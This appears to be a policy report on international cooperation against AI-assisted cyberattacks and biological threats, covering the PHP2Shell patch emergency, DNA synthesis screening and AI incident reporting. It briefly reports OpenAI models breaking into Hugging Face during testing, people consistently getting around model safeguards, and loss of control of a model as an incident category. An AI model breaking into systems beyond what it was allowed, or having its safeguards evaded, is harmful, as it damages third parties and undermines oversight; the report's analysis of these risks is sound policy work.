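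On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not fundamentally new, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

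Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7 a day in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the number can't be determined from a count of reports. Some of the increase could also come from organisations getting better at noticing or reporting break-ins.

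### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The most detailed public example of an international patching effort under time pressure began four days after the period covered by those Japanese figures. It aimed to fix two flaws in PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that they had existed for more than a decade.

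PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since 2024, when the language had its first outside security audit in several years. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) quotes the PHP Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, on why they hadn't repaired it. Every option risked breaking existing websites, creating a new weakness or forcing changes to many add-ons written by other programmers. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. The security team decides by consensus, and the few people who understood that part of the code had other work, so the repair stalled and restarted for months.

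AI helped determine how dangerous the flaws were. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif, a security firm, found a critical flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both flaws. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while OpenAI and companies such as Wiz and Cloudflare helped test it and prepared other protections.

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that the team opened a private advisory on 27 August and that a developer proposed a repair on 25 September. The final version, dated 18 October, changed 390 files. The participants had agreed to keep quiet until Thursday 22 October. On 20 October, an anonymous post and screenshots of an attack tool appeared online, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP project moved the release forward by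 a day, to 21 October, 55 days after the advisory opened.

Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, had already shipped the repairs to customers. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended this by pointing to reports of attacks. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up and that the company should have waited. However, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) says that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the patches came out. If attackers had already started, waiting didn't protect anyone who could have installed the repair. But early repairs for one company's customers can show attackers what to look for while everyone else remains exposed.

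The leak also led people to spread bad advice. Daubois found that online reports were right about how serious the two flaws were but wrong about most of the details. The most widely repeated stopgap helped against only one of the flaws, and none of the articles he read mentioned the measure that the official advisory listed first for the other. A website owner who followed the rumours could have felt safe while still being open to attack.

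Many owners then struggled to install the fix. According to InfoQ, they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed. *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages. The project published fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that many servers run outdated versions.

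Governments mainly helped to spread the warning. The US cyber agency, CISA, told people to patch immediately, and its EU counterpart, ENISA, took part in a joint statement. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, and organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access.

Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on a large scale shortly after the patches came out, but the mass break-ins many people expected largely did not happen. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. The attacks on the decoys show that the danger was real, but not how many ordinary sites attackers would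 have taken over if everyone had patched at the usual speed.

The episode also shows how little money supports software that many organisations use. The PHP Foundation called the two-year delay "a structural failure" and asked the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). Those companies are spread over many countries, and each has a reason to let the others pay.

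### OpenAI's process for the next emergency

On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for handling other critical flaws in software that many products share. Zorz (2026) describes the stages in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a repair. They also use frontier models to look for ways around it.
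2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example, or a distributor might adapt the repair to an older version.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the repair and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and keep helping people to install it.

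The maintainers decide which organisations hear about a flaw early, based on each one's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep the information safe. Each participant gets only the information it needs, so one might receive a list of signs of intrusion and another a working demonstration of the attack. If attackers start using the flaw, or if the information leaks, the group reconsiders the disclosure date.

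A rule of that kind might have prevented the argument over Chainguard if the participants had agreed beforehand on what counts as evidence of an attack. OpenAI leaves other questions open, including how long the secrecy should last and what to do about old versions that no longer get fixes. It also asks whether governments should ever use a flaw to break into and patch systems they are authorised to manage but have been locked out of.

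The criteria for early notice could easily exclude poorer countries, because a small response team that has never handled such a secret can't show that it has kept one. In the PHP case, OpenAI and its partners brought in three American bodies, including the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and unnamed "international partners". FIRST could help by vouching for teams in advance, so that busy maintainers don't have to judge a foreign ministry's security during an emergency.

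### Who gets the strongest models first?

Defenders can find flaws before attackers do only if their models are at least as good as the attackers'. AI companies have therefore begun to give some defenders early access to their most capable systems, but they disagree on how many defenders should get it.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and kept it from general release because criminals could misuse it. It initially gave private access to a small group of organisations and formed a coalition, Project Glasswing, that includes its competitor Google. At least one foreign public body, the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested the model. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) cites that test as evidence of what the institute called a "step change" in AI's cyber abilities. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, also says that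 by June, global software providers and key British financial institutions were using "the latest models" and finding many flaws to patch, though she doesn't name the models.

OpenAI prefers to give more defenders access and check who they are. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), also from April, argues against limiting such models to a few chosen organisations. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted users models that refuse fewer requests, and only vetted security companies and researchers get the most permissive ones. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, argues that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models. If so, attackers could still harm a hospital even if its defenders were denied the best model.

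That argument is strongest for ordinary crime, such as deceptive emails and attacks on unpatched machines. It is weaker for unknown flaws like the ones in PHP, where the best models may help an attacker in ways that older ones can't. Each additional user also adds an account that someone could steal or resell. The UK's cyber agency found attackers using illicitly resold model access in the autumn, so vetting customers only when they sign up isn't enough.

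Some organisations have no staff to run a frontier model. In August 2026, OpenAI began to reach them by putting its models into the products of security firms that serve organisations around the world (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). A hospital in Kenya or Peru could use the models this way, but only if it can afford the product.

OpenAI has also committed $1 billion of subsidised access for defenders with few resources, "starting with the United States", and aims for them to use it within six months. Operators of essential services, such as water systems, come first. The subsidy covers only access to OpenAI's own products, so it doesn't pay for staff to install the repairs. It also favours a country that already has more security specialists than most. Other countries can benefit when an American water company finds a flaw in widely used software, because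 this can lead to a patch for everyone, but not when the flaw is in the company's own settings. They would gain more from the subsidy if recipients had to report flaws in such software to its maintainers.

Smaller countries might get better terms by negotiating together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers are stronger on cybersecurity when they work together. They have a reason not to depend on one supplier, since they can lose access suddenly. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

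### What OpenAI wants governments to require

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on the same day as the PHP patches, describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can help defenders more than attackers, before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. OpenAI wants governments to require AI developers, model hosts, the businesses that build on models and their users to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to modernise defences and strengthen public institutions.

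OpenAI's support for binding security duties is a change from a year earlier, when it asked for minimal new regulation of most AI. Its own models had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave it a reason to reconsider. McKinney and Python (2026) criticize large AI companies over that and similar incidents in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They argue that the companies neglected basic precautions while testing their models on internet-connected systems, and noticed most of the resulting breaches only long afterwards. On that view, a government should make sure developers can contain their own models before paying them to protect anyone else.

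There is a related dispute over what public money should buy. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter, published as OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Deutsche Telekom and Japan's NTT DATA, but none of the large Chinese technology companies. They ask governments and AI developers to provide more funding, tools, model access and practical help to under-resourced operators of critical infrastructure, according to CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense*. A critic quoted by CPO Magazine would first pay for the basics, such as taking industrial controllers off the public internet, dividing networks into sections and keeping backups.

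The British evidence supports the critic, since good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that the cyber agency saw. The PHP case is the exception, because website owners couldn't install a fix that didn't exist yet. A poor country with little money for security would probably do best to spend it on basics that other countries can't handle for it, such as maintaining a hospital's backups, and rely on those countries to find flaws in shared software and tell it about them.

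### How central banks are preparing

Banks have more money for security than hospitals, but they depend on one another and on the same few technology suppliers. In her speech in June 2026, Breeden called AI's hacking abilities her "most proximate" concern for financial stability. Banks, their suppliers, and the energy and telecoms companies they rely on all have to patch quickly. She cited a warning from the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that the time left to prepare is months, not years.

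Patching in a hurry can itself cause failures. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Breeden therefore wants banks to be able to recover from a bad patch as well as from an attack, and wants regulators to treat simultaneous failures at several firms as more likely. Plans for recovering from a computer failure usually assume that the rest of the financial system is working, so regulators need tests in which the rest of the system is disrupted too.

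Breeden compares a bank whose computers stop working with one that runs out of money. When a bank runs out of money, deposit insurance gives customers their savings, and the largest banks issue debt that can absorb losses so that they can keep operating. Nothing equivalent exists for a bank whose computers stop working. Breeden asks whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in the "Power Banking" programme that Ukraine started in 2022. She also asks whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems on machines with no software installed. She leaves these questions open, and each measure would cost banks a lot of money for equipment they hope never to use.

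International work was at an earlier stage. On 17 June, the G7's leaders asked their group of financial cyber experts to improve information sharing "as appropriate" and to identify good practices. A week earlier, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, had opened a consultation on how financial firms can adopt AI responsibly. The consultation mainly concerns the firms' own use of AI, but the attacks that worry Breeden could come from anyone using AI. The Board's most directly useful contribution may be the common format for reporting incidents that it published in 2025. During an attack, a bank that operates in twenty countries could use it to send all of its regulators the same information instead of filling in twenty different forms.

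### Does sharing knowledge of flaws help attackers?

The main objection to this cooperation is that anyone who learns of a flaw before a fix exists can exploit it, including the governments that receive a warning. Secrecy is a weakest-link good, meaning that a single leak ends it, so the risk grows quickly with the number of people told. If each organisation has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, and leaks are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is 90% for 10 organisations but only 37% for 100.

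The PHP embargo failed, but only after most of the work was done. The flaws stayed out of public view for nearly eight weeks, and the final repair was ready two days before the leak. Defenders lost about a day of preparation because of the leak. If the flaws had leaked in September, website owners would have had no repair to install and could have done little except disconnect their sites.

Keeping a flaw secret has a worse record than sharing it. PHP's developers kept quiet about one flaw for two years without fixing it, and then two security firms independently found it. A criminal group with a good AI model probably could have found it too. As AI makes flaws easier to find, secrecy is likely to last less time and so be less useful.

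Intelligence services raise a harder problem because some of them look for software flaws to exploit. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for use in its own operations until others obtained its tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including unpatched machines in British hospitals. If the agency had reported the flaw when it found it, owners would have had much longer to install the patch.

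A law that makes companies report security flaws to the state can tempt the state to exploit them. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, usually well before a fix exists. Critics fear that Chinese intelligence services use the reports. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports within 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so the reports reveal less.

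OpenAI's process reduces the risk by bringing in governments after work on the repair has begun and by giving each participant only the details it needs. Some risk remains, because even a hint about which part of a program is faulty may be enough for a capable AI system to find the flaw. For governments that distrust each other, such as China and the United States, the safest arrangement is probably to share early details only within small groups that have a practical reason to know, and to release the finished patch to everyone at the same time, since both countries can install it without trusting each other.

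## What would cooperation against AI-assisted biological threats involve?

Countries can cooperate against biological threats by checking who buys synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early, protecting people from infection, and developing and sharing medicines. Some of these measures resemble cybersecurity, but people can't avoid a pathogen while they wait for a vaccine as easily as the owner of a vulnerable server can disconnect it while waiting for a patch. A new vaccine takes months at best, so it is important to stop an attack early. The most promising place to do so is at the companies that make DNA to order.

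### How much might AI help an attacker?

AI could make it easier to cause biological harm in two ways. Chatbots can explain research papers and suggest why an experiment failed, which might let people with little training attempt work that used to require an expert. Biological design tools, which propose new proteins or genetic sequences, might extend what skilled people can do. Drug developers use chatbots and design tools for these same capabilities.

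The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that AI models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the models' safeguards. Those tests mostly measure knowledge, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks related to virology. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance, though the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

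The trial is reassuring about models from mid-2025, but these are now well behind the frontier. Too few people in either group finished for the trial to detect a modest effect, and it didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists. Bengio and colleagues list more such studies among their research priorities, along with screening DNA orders worldwide. Screening would be useful whatever those studies find.

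### How a supplier checks an order

A laboratory that needs a gene usually sends the sequence to a supplier online and receives the DNA by post. A careful supplier does the following before making it:

1. Software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, a specialist decides whether the match matters. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so false alarms are common.
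3. The supplier checks that the customer is who they claim to be, works for a real institution and has a legitimate use for the DNA.
4. The supplier then fills the order, asks for more information or refuses, and reports serious concerns to the authorities.

It isn't expensive to check whether the customer behind a flagged order is legitimate. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes a cost of €100 per check and notes that some companies put it at $20.

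Gene synthesis companies started screening orders before governments asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. Private developers had screening software ready for suppliers by the mid-2000s. In 2009, several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders and customers. The consortium has estimated that its members, some of them Chinese, have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

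### Where screening is compulsory

| | Main rule | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and the suppliers they buy from, fully from October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Nobody until it becomes law; then suppliers across the EU |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
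| China | Biosecurity Law of 2021 | Buyers of listed equipment and biological agents must register them, but the law has no specific duty to screen DNA orders |

The American policy is the most detailed. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers mostly certified their own compliance under the 2024 framework that the policy replaces. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening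 software, and the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The policy also applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

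Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and undercuts those that do. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026) reports several American scientists' views in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back older benchtop machines, and that it does not apply outside the United States.

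Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. In January 2026, the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. A related House bill, introduced in August, is still in committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). Industry has shown little opposition. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and the heads of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Suppliers that already screen would gain from a law that makes their cheaper competitors do the same. Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress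 ends in January 2027.

In Europe, the law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes duties to screen and report orders for high-risk products, rules for benchtop machines, and an advisory group that would watch for new risks, including those from AI models. But these provisions are part of a much larger biotechnology industry bill. When health ministers discussed the bill in June 2026, they split over whether to give some new medicines an extra year of market protection, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). This dispute about drug prices could delay the DNA rules, which few people object to.

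RAND's study estimates that, after subtracting costs, voluntary guidance would be worth €193 million a year to Europe, a condition attached to EU research grants €1.1 billion, and a law covering all suppliers €4.6 billion. The American policy resembles the grant condition, which in this model provides about a quarter of the benefit of a law. The figures depend on guesses about how often rare disasters happen and how much screening deters people, so the ranking is more credible than the amounts. Sentinel Bio, one of the study's funders, also campaigns for screening.

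### Reaching suppliers in other countries

National rules can influence suppliers abroad. A DNA company in Asia that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will have to meet American standards. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that this commercial incentive could spread screening around the world without a treaty. The incentive would work best on large exporters. A small company that sells only within its own region loses nothing by ignoring the American rules, and an attacker may need only one such supplier.

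Countries with few specialists can adopt an international standard instead of drafting their own rules. ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, sets requirements for companies that make genes, including checks on sequences and customers. It is voluntary, but governments can write it into law and universities into purchasing contracts. The standard doesn't show whether a company's software recognises dangerous sequences, so NIST's testing is a useful addition.

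The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), founded in Geneva in 2024, offers free, open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism to suppliers that can't afford a commercial product. It also works on international standards. IBBIS can make screening easier for companies that want to do it, but it can't require any company to screen.

By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Up to a fifth of companies could still be careless if the first target is met, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from finding out which ones they are. The American list of approved suppliers makes this harder. Honest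 buyers need the list, but attackers can use it to see which companies are missing, although some of those may screen their orders without having sought approval.

### A test with AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software checks for resemblance to known dangers, but an AI design tool can propose a protein that might do the same job as a natural one with a noticeably different sequence. The Tech (2025) reports that in October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker tried this with one toxin while preparing for a workshop. Nearly all the redesigned sequences passed the checks of four DNA companies. A biosecurity official from the White House's National Security Council saw the paper at the workshop and advised the researchers not to circulate it.

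Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) then ran a larger test in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used freely available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins and put them through four screening programs. They made none of the proteins, but used predicted structures to estimate which variants were most likely to work.

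The programs caught nearly all of the natural proteins but did much worse on the redesigned variants. One program flagged only 23% of the variants. After the developers updated their software, the programs flagged 72% of the variants on average, and 97% of those most likely to work. The 97% figure is more important because a variant that doesn't work is harmless. Developers could have raised the 72% figure by lowering the threshold for flagging, but specialists would then have had more false alarms to review.

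The researchers handled the weakness much as security professionals handle a software flaw. They privately told the developers of the screening programs and the US government, and published the full results only after the repair. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, describe an effort that included Microsoft, the software developers, two American DNA manufacturers, IBBIS in Geneva and a scientist at the University of Birmingham in England. The group was mostly American, but suppliers in other countries received the repair when the developers updated the programs those suppliers use. The most sensitive data remain private, and IBBIS decides which researchers may see them.

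This went more smoothly than the PHP repair, partly because a handful of programs do much of the world's screening. The same arrangement would be harder to use with an affected supplier in a country whose government distrusts the United States, because nobody has agreed whom to tell there.

The patch to screening software won't work indefinitely. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that two of the four patched programs did well on a harder version of the test and that upgrades improved the other two, but it still called for new methods. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised the more distant problem of predicting which entirely new proteins could be dangerous. Google DeepMind has built a prototype that adds a hidden watermark to AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*.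 A supplier could use a watermark to trace where a design came from, but only if the designer used a tool that adds one.

### Detecting an outbreak early

If screening fails, the number of people who fall ill depends heavily on how soon someone detects the outbreak. When infections double every five days, an outbreak detected 20 days earlier is one-sixteenth the size.

Doctors are usually the first to report an outbreak, when they see several patients with the same unusual illness. That can be too late for a disease that spreads before it causes symptoms. Laboratories can also test wastewater from cities, airports and aircraft. Most tests look for one known pathogen, whereas metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and might reveal an engineered virus that nobody was looking for. Metagenomic sequencing is still expensive, and analysts have to find the few suspicious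 fragments in a huge amount of harmless material.

A network of laboratories in many countries has a better chance of catching an outbreak near its source if they share samples and genetic data. However, when South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that expects the same treatment may wait for more evidence before reporting, and each five-day delay doubles the outbreak. Promises of financial help and limits on travel bans would reduce the harm to countries that report early.

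Shared samples also help investigators work out who released a pathogen. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a deterrent in itself. It could discourage a government from attacking, but probably not a person who doesn't care about being caught.

### Masks and clean air

Well-fitting reusable respirators can protect the people who keep hospitals, power stations and food supplies running, even before anyone has identified the disease. Ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light remove or inactivate airborne pathogens in buildings. They also reduce colds and flu, so they are useful even if no attack comes.

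Countries can do most of this alone, but few make all their own equipment. By April 2020, according to the World Trade Organization, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies. Each government was trying to protect its own people, but together the restrictions worsened the shortage in countries without factories. Governments could agree in advance to keep exports open, but such a promise would be hard to keep in a crisis. Spreading production over several regions and filling stockpiles beforehand would be safer. For air-cleaning equipment, governments could at least share technical standards, so that manufacturers can sell the same products everywhere.

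### Medicines and vaccines

A stockpile helps only against diseases that somebody anticipated, so the response to a new disease has to be fast. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months later. In 2021, the G7 countries backed a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat.

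AI may shorten vaccine design, but clinical trials and manufacturing took most of the time in 2020. To meet the 100-day goal, countries would need prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, hospitals in several regions ready to run joint trials, and regulators that accept one another's evidence. Even then, people would have to rely on masks, clean air and distancing for more than three months.

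Sharing vaccines once they are developed is a separate problem. At the end of 2021, a year after COVID-19 vaccination began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness because screening is only one of many tools and can't help against natural pandemics.

### What the treaties require

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It also forbids helping anyone acquire them, and requires each member country to prevent these activities on its own territory. Nearly 190 states have joined. Israel hasn't signed the convention, and Egypt has signed but not ratified it.

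The great weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention is that it has no verification system. The Soviet Union was a founding member and ran an enormous secret weapons programme anyway. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected it in 2001. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. In September 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to verify the convention. Software might help analysts spot suspicious purchases or publications, but it can't show what happens inside a closed laboratory, and the equipment for making a vaccine is much the same as the equipment for making a weapon.

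The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations cover outbreaks of any origin. They require 196 states to maintain a basic ability to detect and respond to disease, and to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may become an international emergency. A similar rule could apply to AI incidents. The WHO can also follow up unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, but it can't send inspectors without permission or punish a government for staying silent. Many poorer countries lack the laboratories to meet their obligations. The United States rejected a set of amendments to the regulations in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026, which reduced the organisation's budget and its access to American data.

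The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is meant to fix the unequal sharing of medicines. Countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The members left the details of this exchange to an annex, which they must adopt before countries can sign the agreement. The agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The United States, home to some of the largest vaccine makers, took no part in the final negotiations. Russia and Iran were among the 11 countries that abstained in the committee vote.

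None of the three specifically requires DNA orders to be screened. The convention comes closest, because it already obliges its members to prevent biological weapons at home. Members could agree at their next review conference, due by 2027, that this duty includes screening. The conference decides by consensus, so one government could block the idea, but the others could still adopt the same screening standard in their own laws.

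## How could countries warn each other of AI incidents and respond together?

Governments have agreed to warn each other about dangerous disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, but no comparable treaty covers AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Some laws require AI companies to report incidents to a government, but that government can usually decide for itself whether to tell anyone abroad. A system for warning other countries would need seven parts:

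1. A shared definition of an incident, so that every country reports the same kinds of event.
2. A severity scale, so that an official who reads a warning at night knows whether to wake a minister.
3. A deadline for the first warning.
4. A named contact in each country who answers at any hour.
5. A secure channel, because a warning may contain details that an attacker could use.
6. Joint exercises, so that people have practised before a real emergency.
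7. A review after each serious incident, to fix whatever went wrong.

Health and nuclear officials have used most of these parts for decades, and their failures are as useful a guide as their successes.

### How countries report disease outbreaks

Under the International Health Regulations, officials use a short test to decide whether they have to notify the WHO. They ask four questions about an outbreak:

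- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country has 24 hours to notify the WHO. Even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus or a new type of human influenza must be reported without applying the test. Each country also has an office that the WHO can reach at any time.

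Officials can apply this test before they know what caused an outbreak or how many people it will kill. The first three questions would work for AI incidents almost unchanged, which is useful because it may take days to learn that an AI system was involved.

The regulations still depend on local officials passing on bad news. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began seeing patients with an unexplained pneumonia. The WHO first heard of the outbreak on 31 December from public sources, including a notice from the city's health commission, rather than from a formal notification. It asked China for details on 1 January and got them on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours.

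An early warning doesn't guarantee a quick response either. The WHO knew about the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but declared an international emergency only on 8 August, after almost 1,000 people had died. An agreement on AI incidents would have to settle who acts on a warning as well as who sends it.

### How countries report nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident on the evening of 28 April, hours after radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant. Five months later, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

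The convention applies when an accident releases, or will probably release, radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger people in another country. The government responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It has to give the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by whatever others need to know to protect themselves. Each member names a contact available around the clock. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, though a country may report them voluntarily.

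The weak point is that the country responsible for an accident decides whether it has to be reported. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility and no country has ever reported an accident that would explain the cloud. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report.

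Other countries detected both releases by measuring radiation in their own air. An AI incident would be harder for them to detect on their own. A hospital can see that its computers have stopped working, but the evidence that an AI agent was responsible may exist only in a private company's logs.

Nuclear officials also share a severity scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. The scale is meant for explaining events to the public, and it is a poor guide in the first hours. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the maximum, on 12 April. Waiting for a reliable rating would have delayed a warning to neighbouring countries by a month, so for AI incidents it would be safer to send the warning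 first and correct the rating later.

Mengesha treats the health regulations and the nuclear scale as models for AI, but expects AI incidents to be harder to classify. For example, a cyberattack could disable a biology laboratory's safety systems, and officials would have to decide whether to call the cyber agency, the health ministry or both.

### What should count as an AI incident?

Researchers have begun to test possible definitions on real cases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria and applies them to ten incidents. An official works through the criteria in order, then decides whether to "escalate" the incident because countries need to respond together, "alert" others because they should know about it, or "discard" it.

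Three kinds of event are always escalated, even if nobody has been harmed yet: an AI system helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's parameters, and a developer losing control of a model. This list is modelled on the WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report. For other events, the official considers how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires help from abroad, and whether any of the damage is permanent. Near misses can also lead to an alert.

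Five of the ten incidents came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, serious events in which AI had an obvious role, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign. They were less suited to harm that builds up gradually. At one point, users of the chatbot Grok were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people every hour. A single image would not have reached the threshold, so the criteria caught the case only because they let officials count related events as one.

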